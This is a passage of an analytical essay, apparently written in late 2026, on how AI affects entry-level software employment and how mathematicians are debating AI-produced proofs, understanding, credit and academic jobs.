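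Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at the firms they studied grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The researchers say that young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other three groups. By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

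Firms mostly hired fewer young workers rather than firing those they had. The rate at which people left their jobs fell, and it fell at least as much for young workers in the most exposed occupations as for those in the least exposed. Almost everyone aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 had been younger than 22 when ChatGPT came out, so the number of workers in this age group falls quickly if firms stop replacing those who turn 26.

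Pay hardly differed between occupations more and less exposed to AI. Among people who stayed at the same firm, base pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed work, at all ages. But base pay excludes bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of a software engineer's earnings, so these figures may miss some of the adjustment.

Another of the six findings is that employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people tend to hand tasks over to AI rather than work through them with it. This is based on data Anthropic publishes about which tasks people bring to Claude and how they use it. An occupation that scored one standard deviation higher on handing tasks over had about 10% lower employment growth at ages 22 to 25, and the effect shrank steadily with age. Where people mostly worked with Claude, there was no such decline, and workers over 40 did slightly better than average.

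### Software developers on their own

The same pattern is stronger among software developers. A dashboard from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, last updated in July 2026, shows a large fall in employment for developers aged 22 to 25, modest falls for the next-youngest groups, and growth for everyone older. The dashboard covers the same kind of firms as the study, so it leaves out companies founded in the past few years.

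That omission could matter more for programmers than for most people. In Stack Overflow's survey, the share of respondents who work in one-person organisations rose from about 4% to over 10% in a year. Some may be building products alone with AI agents, as the site suggests, and others may have failed to find a job. Stack Overflow also reports that the share who call themselves freelance or self-employed barely changed, so different wording may explain part of the jump. In the freelance market for coding since 2022, one study found fewer job posts and another found more work for web developers.

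Total employment of developers may well have grown at these firms even if graduates struggled to get in, because the youngest workers were a small part of the workforce. Across all occupations, people aged 22 to 25 held only 7.4% of jobs in November 2022. Job advertisements don't help much to settle the question, since research cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggests that generative AI leads employers to post more jobs that they have less intention of filling.

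Base pay rose somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older ones after ChatGPT came out, though the difference had shrunk by 2026. This may be the same selection effect as with the illustrators, since average pay rises if companies stop hiring lower-paid developers. It doesn't necessarily mean that firms value young developers more.

### Knowledge from books and knowledge from practice

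Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people write down and teach, more easily than tacit knowledge, which they gain from practice. A new graduate learned to write a sorting algorithm from a textbook that Claude has in effect read too. A senior engineer may also know that the billing system fails on the last day of the month, and who in another department understands why. A model can't learn that from text unless somebody has written it down.

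To test the idea, the researchers scored occupations on both kinds of knowledge. The codified score depends mainly on how much formal education a job requires, with extra weight for subjects such as mathematics and law. The tacit score depends on required work experience and on-the-job training, and on activities such as coaching people and resolving conflicts. Entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations that relied more on codified knowledge, while employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in those that relied more on tacit knowledge.

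The second result is more robust. The link between codified knowledge and weak entry-level growth loses statistical significance once the researchers control for how many graduates an occupation employs. This isn't surprising, since the codified score largely measures education.

The scores are also assigned to whole occupations, so a developer of 23 and one of 53 get the same two numbers, and the data can't show that the older one kept her job because of what she had learned in practice. She may have kept it because she is harder to dismiss, or because her employer finds it easier to cancel a vacancy than to lose someone who knows the company. I find the theory plausible for programming, but there is still little evidence for it.

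### Other explanations for the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as patterns and do not claim to have measured AI's effect. Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Remote work may also have made firms less willing to hire people who need training.

The table shows the gap in employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, at firms with records since 2018. The first figure differs slightly from 19% because the table compares only those two fifths.

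| What the estimate takes into account | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 (not statistically significant) |

Interest rates make almost no difference here. But the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected software companies that depended on cheap money from investors. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that the measure does not distinguish young workers from old.

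Remote work also explains little in these data. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job postings, found that it accounted for much of the link between AI exposure and weak hiring of juniors. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to follow the same method with payroll records, they still found a link with AI. The two teams' data probably differ in some way that nobody has yet identified.

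Taking account of education makes the most difference, cutting the gap by half. If graduates have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figure is better. But if AI is good at exactly what universities teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect, and the larger figure is better. The payroll data can't settle this, partly because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has a workforce in which more than 35% hold degrees.

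To test the over-hiring explanation, Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded all computer occupations, and the gap barely changed. When they excluded technology firms instead, it shrank only slightly. This shows that something happened to young workers outside technology too, but over-hiring may still have mattered for young programmers, because the first test leaves them out. In their note on interest rates, the researchers say that young developers' losses have several causes.

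When the researchers compared young workers with others at the same firm, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024. This also suggests that factors other than AI probably caused at least part of the earlier fall, which is plausible because the coding tools of early 2023 could do little without constant help.

The study's headline result used to be the comparison within firms, which put the relative decline at 13% in one early version and 16% in the next. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the August revision, that these estimates still point in the same direction but have become more sensitive to technical choices. They now lead with the simpler 19% figure, which can't rule out that exposed young people happened to work for firms that were struggling anyway.

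Even the raw numbers depend partly on how the researchers handled missing job titles. About 30% of the records lacked a title, and the researchers filled in many of these from the same worker's other records. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 12% with those records included and by 8% without them.

The gap also began to change before ChatGPT existed. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, then lost ground from mid-2020. By November 2022 they were back to roughly their 2018–19 position, but the gap has since widened by another 17 or 18 points, which a return to normal would not explain.

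### Evidence of little effect

The American Community Survey, a government survey, shows a much smaller gap than the payroll data. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers grew 2.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed fifth, a difference that chance could explain. The gap in the payroll data for the same period was 13.2 points.

Most of the disagreement between the payroll data and the survey comes from education, health care and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, where many programmers work, the two nearly match, at 23.1 points in the payroll data and 21.3 in the survey. So the 19% figure may be about right for the offices where people write software, even if it is a poor guide to the whole economy.

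Humlum and Vestergaard reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations, including software development, and linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours. Neither earnings nor hours changed significantly for workers who had adopted chatbots or at workplaces that encouraged their use.

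Both studies could be right. The Danish study covers people who already had jobs, and only up to 2024, while the American gap comes from people firms did not hire and has grown since 2024. It is also harder to blame AI for what happened in 2023 if the workers who used it most saw no change in pay or hours.

### A profession that made no claim

Experienced programmers don't fit the simple hypothesis that professions do better when they insist on a human element. Programmers never insisted on one, and AI now writes a large share of their code, yet experienced developers have more jobs at these firms than in 2022. Screenwriters, who did insist on a human element in their contract, lost 42% of their television jobs in a single year.

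This comparison can't show that the claim is useless, let alone harmful. Studios were making fewer series for reasons that had little to do with AI, while companies kept finding uses for more software. Sumner would have skipped the Bun port if AI hadn't made it cheap. A studio that can write scripts more cheaply still has to pay for actors, sets and crews before it can make another series.

The programmers' case shows that experienced workers can keep their jobs without persuading anyone that their work needs a human author. Their employers still wanted their knowledge. Beginners fared badly, and claiming that code needs a human author might have helped them if it had led to rules like the one Hollywood's writers won, which requires some series to employ extra writers during filming. But few programmers have a union contract that could require a company to hire, for example, two junior engineers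 for every senior one.

### Judgment and responsibility

Experienced engineers might object that they do insist on a human element, which they call judgment and responsibility. Someone has to decide what to build, notice when the code is subtly wrong, and answer for it when a payment system goes down.

In a 2026 Stack Overflow survey, 48% of respondents said they trusted AI's output when they could easily check it, but only 6.6% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions. Developers who use AI use it mainly to write code in areas they know (67%), and far less to deploy or run the systems that customers depend on (20%). Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that experienced developers still turn first to technical documentation, while junior developers may start with AI.

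But a claim about judgment is mostly a claim about quality, and it holds only as long as engineers have better judgment than AI. The Bun port suggests that this advantage is shrinking. Reviewing other people's code is a large part of senior engineers' work, and Claude did most of the reviewing for the port. Sumner's judgment still mattered, but he was the only person needed to supply it for half a million lines of code. He chose to translate everything at once, spotted the empty placeholders, and made sure that the tests were really running before he merged the code.

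Responsibility is closer to a true human-element claim, because people will still want someone to hold accountable even if the models improve. A hospital that buys scheduling software wants a supplier who will answer the phone and pay for any damage it causes. But that supplier is usually a company, and the hospital doesn't care how many engineers it employs. A patient, by contrast, needs a licensed doctor for each consultation. Most software doesn't need a licensed engineer to sign it off, so responsibility alone protects few programming jobs.

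Engineers' public claims about the value of their judgment do not seem to be what protects them. Customer service representatives have no such public campaign, and many customers would rather not have to call them at all. Yet according to the Stanford dashboard, their employment has followed much the same pattern as that of developers, with noticeable falls for the two youngest groups and growth for the rest. The broader gap for young workers also hardly changes when the researchers leave out computer occupations. It seems more likely that employers value experience when it makes AI more useful, regardless of what experienced workers say about it in public.

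It is unclear where future senior engineers will come from if companies hire fewer graduates, since people gain tacit knowledge by doing the work. Suppose a company hires 20 graduates a year and a quarter of them become senior engineers there after eight years, so it gains five a year. If it cuts its intake to eight, it saves twelve salaries at once, but from the ninth year it gains only two senior engineers annually. Each company can hope to hire people trained elsewhere, but that works only if other companies keep training them. Managers may also expect AI to have a senior engineer's judgment by then. If they are right, today's experienced engineers are less protected than they appear from the payroll figures.

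## Mathematicians on what their work is for

Many mathematicians now claim that their work needs a person, which programmers have rarely said of theirs. A computer can check a proof as impersonally as it runs a program, but these mathematicians say that the product of mathematics is human understanding and that theorems are only a means to it. The dispute became urgent in the autumn of 2026, when AI solved problems that had been open for generations.

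### Three months of results

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations that describe how fluids move. It was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize since 2000. In *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, Howlett called that week perhaps the most consequential in the history of mathematics.

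Four weeks later, on 6 October, OpenAI released over 700 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems in all. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, and most of the rest were general proofs. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

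Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The hypothesis says where a certain function equals zero, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof by working with Claude over many attempts, whereas almost all of OpenAI's October results came from a simple prompt. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after volunteers had confirmed that the code proves the right statement and several independent programs had accepted the proof.

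djbinder (2026) writes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that nothing like this wave of solutions had happened before in the history of science. Only a few years earlier, people mocked the leading AI models because they couldn't multiply numbers reliably.

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Alpöge did not publish a readable version of his proof because his attempts to get one from Claude ran to over 250,000 pages. At 50 pages a day, reading that many would take nearly 14 years. Mathematicians therefore knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true before anyone fully understood why.

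### Thurston's answer

The best-known argument that this is not enough comes from William Thurston, an American geometer who won the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, in 1982. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), he rejected the popular picture of mathematicians as people who start from axioms and produce theorems, and asked instead how they advance human understanding of mathematics.

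One of Thurston's examples was the four-colour theorem. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved, with a huge computer calculation, that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. The proof caused an argument. Thurston thought this was because people wanted to know why four colours were enough, and the calculation didn't help them see why. He thought the argument had little to do with doubts about the result.

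Thurston also showed that someone can know a formal definition but few of the ideas that make it useful. He listed seven ways to think about the derivative of a function, a basic idea in calculus, including the slope of a graph, a rate of change, and what a curve looks like under an ever stronger microscope. He remembered learning each one as something new, even though they all describe the same thing.

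He had a personal reason to write the essay. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised mathematicians who announce results without full proofs, and had described one of his results as "a grand insight delivered with beautiful but insufficient hints". According to *Mathematical Illustration* (2026), people who quote the essay often forget that he was defending his own work. Jaffe and Quinn replied in *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”* that understanding comes on many levels, and that a mathematician of his extraordinary power should be careful about generalising from himself to what others need.

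That dispute was about how much detail people should put into their proofs. Thurston expected computers to help with formal checking, but he thought formal proofs were still out of reach and mostly irrelevant. He did not have to consider a machine that could also find the proofs.

### The Leiden Declaration

In September 2025 about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and others met in the Dutch city of Leiden to discuss the automation of mathematics. Sixteen of them then drafted the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), published on 2 June. More than 2,600 people have signed it, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. The declaration lists five values and a threat to each.

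| What mathematicians value | How AI threatens it |
|---|---|
| Proofs give certainty and show why a result is true | AI produces plausible arguments that may be wrong and are hard to review |
| Results have authors who take credit and responsibility | AI models use published work without citing it |
| Anyone can, in principle, check an argument without private knowledge or equipment | Rewards may shift to those who have the companies' tools and are willing to use them |
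| Experts judge work by shared standards of depth and difficulty | Companies announce results in press releases before experts can judge them |
| Mathematics produces understanding as well as results, and mathematicians choose its direction | Research may drift towards problems that suit AI, and understanding may disappear for good |

The signatories ask mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, credit the people whose work it draws on, and take full responsibility for any errors. They want only people to count as authors. They ask professional bodies to insist on peer review, to consider requiring human descriptions of the main arguments in AI proofs, and to support public laboratories that don't depend on industry. They want governments to regulate AI companies and not "believe the hype", and they want the companies to follow the standards that mathematicians expect of one another.

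The declaration accepts that people do mathematics for many reasons, including practical ones, and places understanding alongside results without ranking them. Harris (2026), one of its drafters, goes further in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* and says that the primary goal of mathematics is to expand human understanding.

The first threat in the table, unreliable proofs, soon became less convincing as a general objection to AI mathematics. The drafters were thinking of the technology of May 2026, and they warned that even a computer-checked proof might prove a statement slightly different from the one people meant. For the Riemann hypothesis, the volunteers checked for exactly that problem in November. The fifth threat does not depend on AI making mistakes, so better AI doesn't remove it and may even make it worse.

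### The Fields medallists' declaration

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields Medal winners published a shorter and angrier statement. One of them, Terence Tao, had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier. By 16 September, more than 7,200 people had signed the statement, which appears in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026).

The medallists argue that famous problems used to work as landmarks, because anyone who solved one had almost certainly found a new idea. Other mathematicians then discussed the idea, simplified it and eventually put it into textbooks. Solving problems was therefore "only a tool and proxy" for insight. If AI companies pursue solutions for their own sake, they may produce no insight for anyone to pass on.

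Homework is similar. A student's correct answers show her teacher that she understands algebra if she worked them out herself, but not if software did.

The medallists add that the mass production of "true/false" statements "could destroy fertile ground". The label "true/false" is unfair to at least some of the later results, which contained ideas for people to learn. Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), found one of his favourite tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems, and called both solutions deeply creative.

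### Whether answers can exhaust a field

In a post on 8 September, Tao (2026) compared good mathematical problems to drinking water, which a country can lack even when an ocean surrounds it. Anyone can ask for a very distant digit of pi, but the answer would teach people nothing. Problems that require new ideas but aren't hopeless are much rarer.

In October, OpenAI released solutions to many open problems that researchers had organised their work around. The mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin wrote that the release included every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public. About nine in ten of the problems that OpenAI set its model remained unsolved.

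Thurston's essay may contain the best evidence that solutions can harm a field. Early in his career he proved major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a couple of years, other mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising students to avoid it. Some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field. He believed plenty of interesting questions remained, but his papers were hard to learn from, and newcomers saw little chance of earning credit for their own theorems.

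He did the opposite when he turned to three-dimensional spaces. He sent about 1,200 people notes explaining his way of thinking, and was slow to publish everything he could prove. Others found their own proofs, and the subject thrived. This is one man's account of two fields that differed in other ways, but it fits the medallists' warning well. OpenAI released hundreds of results in one day. In *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, Calegari (2026) calls the papers "atrociously written".

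Calegari, a number theorist, gives a similar example. In 1983 mathematicians announced that they had classified the finite simple groups, the building blocks of every finite system of symmetries. Interest then cooled, even though deep questions remained. But he draws the more hopeful lesson that solving every central problem in number theory would no more finish the subject than the periodic table finished chemistry, because such problems only mark the limits of what people understand so far. He wants mathematicians to go back over the new solutions, explain them properly and look for what lies beyond them.

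In both examples, humans solved the problems and mathematicians then left the field. So the damage can happen without AI, and mathematicians can partly prevent it by staying. That will be harder if AI also answers their next questions as soon as they ask them.

### Mathematicians who want to solve problems

Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician who also holds the Fields Medal, did not sign. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees that people learn a lot from working on a problem, even if they fail. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that for any power above the second, two positive whole numbers raised to that power never add up to a third one raised to it. He started with cubes and looked at the gaps between them:

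cubes: 0, 1, 8, 27, 64, 125  
gaps: 1, 7, 19, 37, 61  
gaps between the gaps: 6, 12, 18, 24  
and again: 6, 6, 6

He noticed that *n*th powers always end in a constant row, and that the constant is 1 × 2 × … × *n*. This didn't prove Fermat's theorem, but he later understood the topic much better than if a teacher had presented it to him.

Gowers objects to the idea that understanding is the primary goal of mathematics. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do so. Others mainly want to understand and value problems because they lead to insight. He drew this distinction about 25 years ago in his essay *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having people all along the range between the two, and he does not want to tell many of them, himself included, that their temperament is wrong. He says that OpenAI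 has given him free and early access to its models but has never paid him.

The medallists could reply that they were describing the purpose of mathematics, not what motivates individual mathematicians. A footballer may care only about winning, while the league exists to entertain the crowd. But mathematicians haven't settled what mathematics is for either. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) observes that some of his colleagues want to solve problems, some see mathematics as play or poetry, and some believe they are exploring a world that exists independently of them.

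If Gowers is right, mathematicians may lose more to AI than the declaration suggests. They can still gain insight by studying an AI's solution, but that won't satisfy those who wanted to solve the problem first. Nicholas Williams, another mathematician in the Proofs and Prompts collection, stresses that the goal must be human understanding, yet finds it sad that solving problems may no longer distinguish mathematicians.

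### The value of the search

Gans (2026), in *The Mathematicians are struggling*, sees the medallists' letter as a claim that "the journey is the point". Gans, an economist, has some sympathy for this. Readers who fetched a book from a library shelf often found a better one beside it, and they lost that benefit when they began to search online. But Gans has three objections.

Gans points out that people had worked on the Navier–Stokes equations since the 1850s, so any benefits of the search for a solution should have arrived by now. The history of Fermat's Last Theorem suggests otherwise. By 1990 the theorem was about 350 years old, and by Gans's reasoning there was little left to gain from searching for a proof. Andrew Wiles then proved it within five years, using ideas that changed number theory. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) argues that if a machine had produced a valid but unreadable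 proof in 1990, mathematicians would still have had to discover everything that made Wiles's proof important.

Gans also recalls that Grigori Perelman, a reclusive Russian, solved another Millennium problem alone in 2002. Nobody lamented the loss of a destination then, and mathematicians awarded him the Fields Medal. This example is a good reply to anyone who says that the whole community must share the journey, but a weaker defence of AI solutions that nobody can read, because other experts could study Perelman's papers and fill in the details. Perelman also solved only one problem, rather than hundreds in a single day.

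Gans asks what stops people from working on a problem that AI has already solved. If they value the search, they can ignore the answer. Gowers's childhood partly supports this, since he learned from trying to prove the case of cubes even though Euler had done so more than 200 years earlier. But Gowers did not know it had already been proved, and Gans admits that people lack self-control and may need the extra motivation of an unsolved problem. Students solve problems with known answers all the time, so the search can survive as training. It is less clear that an experienced researcher would spend seven years on a theorem whose proof was already available.

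### What counts as understanding

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding. But he argues in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that mathematicians keep changing their minds about what understanding is. They relied first on geometric constructions, then on symbols, then on numerical methods and computer-assisted proofs. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Mathematicians also routinely use theorems whose proofs they haven't studied, so Nguyen sees an AI proof that a computer has checked as just one more tool.

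Nguyen compares hard problems to finding longitude at sea, which once took great ingenuity. GPS receivers now do it, and nobody misses the difficulty. He adds that understanding is "in some sense, a luxury", because the world is full of useful things people don't fully understand.

The comparison with sailors works for people who only need a fact. Number theorists had proved many results by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and they could rely on those results as soon as the Lean check succeeded. Even Thurston acknowledged that people sometimes want a theorem only to quote it. But the comparison fails for Appel and Haken's critics, who wanted the explanation itself, whereas a sailor only wanted to know her position.

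Nguyen's history also leaves out a difference between old and new proofs. No single person understood the whole classification of finite simple groups, but each part had an author who understood it. When an AI proof appears, there may be long stretches that no one understands. Nguyen expects a "village of mathematicians" to study these proofs afterwards, and he thinks this will usefully force them to decide what is worth understanding. Mathematicians seem likely to do this for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but there may not be enough of them to study hundreds of less famous results.

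### An old belief and an older habit

Thurston's essay shows that mathematicians did not invent the claim about understanding to protect themselves from AI. But he was criticizing his own profession for its emphasis on "theorem-credits", which he said slowed mathematics down by undervaluing people who explained and shared ideas.

David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, made a sharper version of this complaint several months before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) distinguishes "official math", a system for deriving theorems from axioms, from "secret math", the intuitions people use to find their way around that system. Bessis says the profession rewards official math even though it depends on secret math. Under its unwritten rules, he says, definitions are worth "zero points" and explaining other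 people's work counts against you.

His own career is an example. He considers two definitions in an unpublished paper to be the real innovation in his work. They made one of his best theorems easy to prove. He then used one of them to settle a well-known conjecture, which permanently raised his standing. He says that in solving the conjecture he was a "social parasite" of the better mathematician he had been when he wrote the definitions.

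Bessis also quotes G. H. Hardy, a leading English mathematician of the last century, who dismissed exposition as "work for second-rate minds". Hardy's remark makes it hard to argue that mathematicians have always put understanding first. It is fairer to say that many believed in doing so, while the profession gave its highest honours to the people who proved the hardest theorems, including the 25 medallists.

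M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich who wrote the other reply published by Proofs and Prompts, agrees with the medallists about understanding but was "completely dissatisfied" with their declaration. Universities and journals rewarded mathematicians for output for decades, so it is strange to blame machines for becoming very good at producing it. Mathematicians' belief in the importance of understanding may be sincere, but it also became much more convenient in 2026. A better test of how seriously they hold it is whether they change what they reward, for example by giving credit for the explanations that Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, wants them to celebrate.

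### If AI also explains well

The claim about understanding has a quality version and an origin version, like the claims of other professions. The quality version is that AI can prove theorems but only people can explain them. Doğan asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but stay bad at explaining them.

In November 2026 AI was still behind on explanation, as the 250,000 unreadable pages show, but it was catching up quickly. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, began writing a guide to the Riemann proof with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that he had a 164-page draft the day after the proof came out and 265 pages the day after that. The second draft still leaves a lot unexplained. It shows that the hypothesis follows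 from 13 other statements, in the language of ordinary number theory, but does not fully prove any of them. Alpöge expects mathematicians to simplify the proof enormously, and a shortened version existed within five days.

Several mathematicians therefore warn their colleagues against basing the value of their work on whatever AI currently does badly. Sauer thinks defending "human qualities" would leave mathematicians with a shrinking role. Litt expects AI to improve faster than universities can adapt. Karthik C. S., Sahai and Xue (2026) object more fundamentally, in *Egoless Mathematics in the AI Era*, that mathematicians who value creativity or taste mainly because machines lack them are still measuring their worth by who performs better.

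Litt thinks people would still need human mathematicians even if a machine could prove theorems, explain them beautifully and ask good new questions, because the machine would not by itself produce human understanding of its answers. This is the origin version, and better AI can't refute it, because a person doesn't understand a proof until she has thought it through herself, however good the explanation.

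But Litt's argument requires only that a person receive the work, whereas the screenwriters and the "Human Authored" novelists say that a person must make it. His argument would hold even if AI discovered every theorem and wrote every textbook, and mathematicians spent their time reading, discussing and teaching. That would be a very different life for Gowers's problem-solvers, but Thurston might not have minded it as much as others would. He wrote that there is joy in learning a way of thinking from a person or a text, as well as in discovering something new.

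### Who has to understand

Some mathematicians give a practical reason for keeping people involved. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that if human experts understood the ideas in all 372 results, they would find new uses for them, some of them practical. But he notes that people may be happy to let AI do the understanding and applying as well. Thurston wrote that theorems are wasted if nobody else learns them, but another AI system could now learn a theorem and build on it.

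If AI can do all of that, the practical argument is much weaker, and the remaining argument is that people want to understand. Djbinder compares mathematicians to professional Go players, who lost to AI a decade ago. Go players can keep competing with each other however strong the machines become, but mathematicians have no equivalent option because a theorem stays proved.

This is true of being first to prove something, but understanding is more like Go. Mathematicians have known for over 2,000 years that there are infinitely many primes. A student who sees why for the first time still gets as much from it as if nobody had seen it before, and she loses nothing if an AI understands the proof too.

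It is harder to say how many people need to understand a result. According to Thurston, mathematical knowledge is held mainly by a community, and papers only support it. He believed that by 1994 few people understood the theory of foliations as well as its experts had two decades earlier, although the papers were still in the library. If only three specialists master the Riemann proof, that understanding could disappear when they retire. An AI that explains well could teach it to others, if anyone still wants to learn it.

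## Jobs, hiring and credit in mathematics

Readers can decide book by book whether to pay for a human author, but theorems are rarely sold. Most research mathematicians earn a university salary that covers both teaching and research, funded by tuition, governments, grants and donors. The claim that mathematics exists for human understanding will therefore protect their jobs only if the people who control those budgets accept it.

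### What universities pay for

In *Mathematics of the Future*, the MIT mathematicians Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) give several reasons to expect continued demand. They think that students will keep wanting human teachers and that universities change slowly. A noticeable share of posts also depends on endowments for academic mathematics, which universities generally can't spend on anything else.

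Koberda and Kontorovich (2026), in *The Dialectical Theorem*, test the teaching argument under the much harsher assumptions that people can no longer add anything to what AI does alone in mathematics, and that agencies, charities and companies stop paying for human research. Kontorovich argues that universities would still need mathematicians, because most students want to learn from people and would pay tuition to do so. His main evidence is how much children disliked lessons on Zoom during the pandemic, even with a live teacher.

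That evidence shows that students dislike sitting alone at a screen. A university could also solve that problem with a classroom, some classmates, an AI tutor and a cheap supervisor. Koberda, who is less confident than his co-author, worries that an AI might become better company than most people, and that many universities could cut their mathematics departments at once, leaving nobody to train the next generation.

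Even if Kontorovich is right, tuition may not pay for research. If a department has 40 professors who each spend half their time teaching, the university could get the same amount of teaching from 20 people who only teach. Kontorovich replies that a teacher needs deep understanding to answer students' hardest questions. This is convincing for a graduate seminar, but much less so for introductory calculus.

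Mathematicians have always found research hard to justify to outsiders. András Juhász, an Oxford professor, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that pure mathematics lies between science and art, which makes it awkward to explain to funding agencies. He admits that he fears for his own job and says colleagues often confuse such fears with the question of what research is for. Collas (2026) writes that the journey towards a result "has never had a price our institution knew how to pay".

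The US National Science Foundation funds a new institute for computer-aided mathematical reasoning at Carnegie Mellon University, according to Boston Review. The institute's stated aim is to help mathematicians use the technology, so the funding doesn't suggest that the agency has given up on human researchers.

### Papers as evidence of understanding

Departments have long relied on research papers to decide whom to hire. The first mathematician to prove a theorem gets the credit and the citations and, with luck, eventually a permanent job. Gutiérrez notes in *A critique of the mathematical economy* (2026) that neither the number of papers nor the number of citations alone determines whether someone is employable. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) adds that the system's imprecision leaves room for people who contribute in other ways.

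Still, the incentives conflict with the claim about understanding. In *Only Anatevka*, Sussman (2026) discusses a petition complaining that AI proofs may force mathematicians to abandon their own work on the same problems, and asks, "Forced by whom?" A researcher is most likely to stop if she needs a job and expects little credit for the second proof.

Mathematicians did not previously have to choose between these goals. In *Reports of my death have been exaggerated*, Hart (2026) explains that training students produced more people to prove theorems, while public talks attracted recruits and helped win funding. If AI proves the theorems, mathematicians need another justification for the training and the talks.

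AI also creates a problem for employers who want people who understand mathematics. A paper used to be good evidence that its author had spent years learning a subject. If anyone can generate one with AI, a hiring committee can't tell from a paper who wrote it, just as the Authors Guild can't tell from a manuscript.

### What young mathematicians expect

Three doctoral students at MIT, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, published *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* in October 2026. They had planned a small questionnaire to help them write to their own department about AI, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). The questionnaire spread, and 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions answered it. The table gives the main results reported by Romero (2026) in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*.

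| Subject of the question | More negative | More positive |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics, compared with a couple of months earlier | About 70% said lower | 9% said higher |
| Getting a tenure-track job | 76% expected it to be harder | 7% expected it to be easier |
| Motivation to do research | 77% felt less | 10% felt more |
| Using AI for research | 55% disliked it | 31% liked it |

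Participation was voluntary and most of the institutions were American, so the results may not represent young mathematicians in general. Worried people also had more reason to answer. The question about staying measured only the direction of the change, so a drop in someone's chance of staying from 90% to 85% counted the same as a drop from 90% to 10%.

Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* reports that 81% of survey respondents had considered changing their plans because of AI, but only 8% had already decided to do so. Almost everyone answered before OpenAI released its hundreds of papers on 6 October, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came later still, so the mood may well be worse now.

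About 17% of respondents, or roughly 46 people, paid $200 a month for the most expensive version of ChatGPT. DeepTech attributes such spending mostly to fear of falling behind in the race to publish. Some respondents had stopped talking about unfinished work, in case a colleague used AI to solve the problem first. One described a visitor who had heard about a problem the group was still working on and then presented an AI-generated proof. If such secrecy becomes common, mathematicians will lose some of the conversations through which they pass on understanding.

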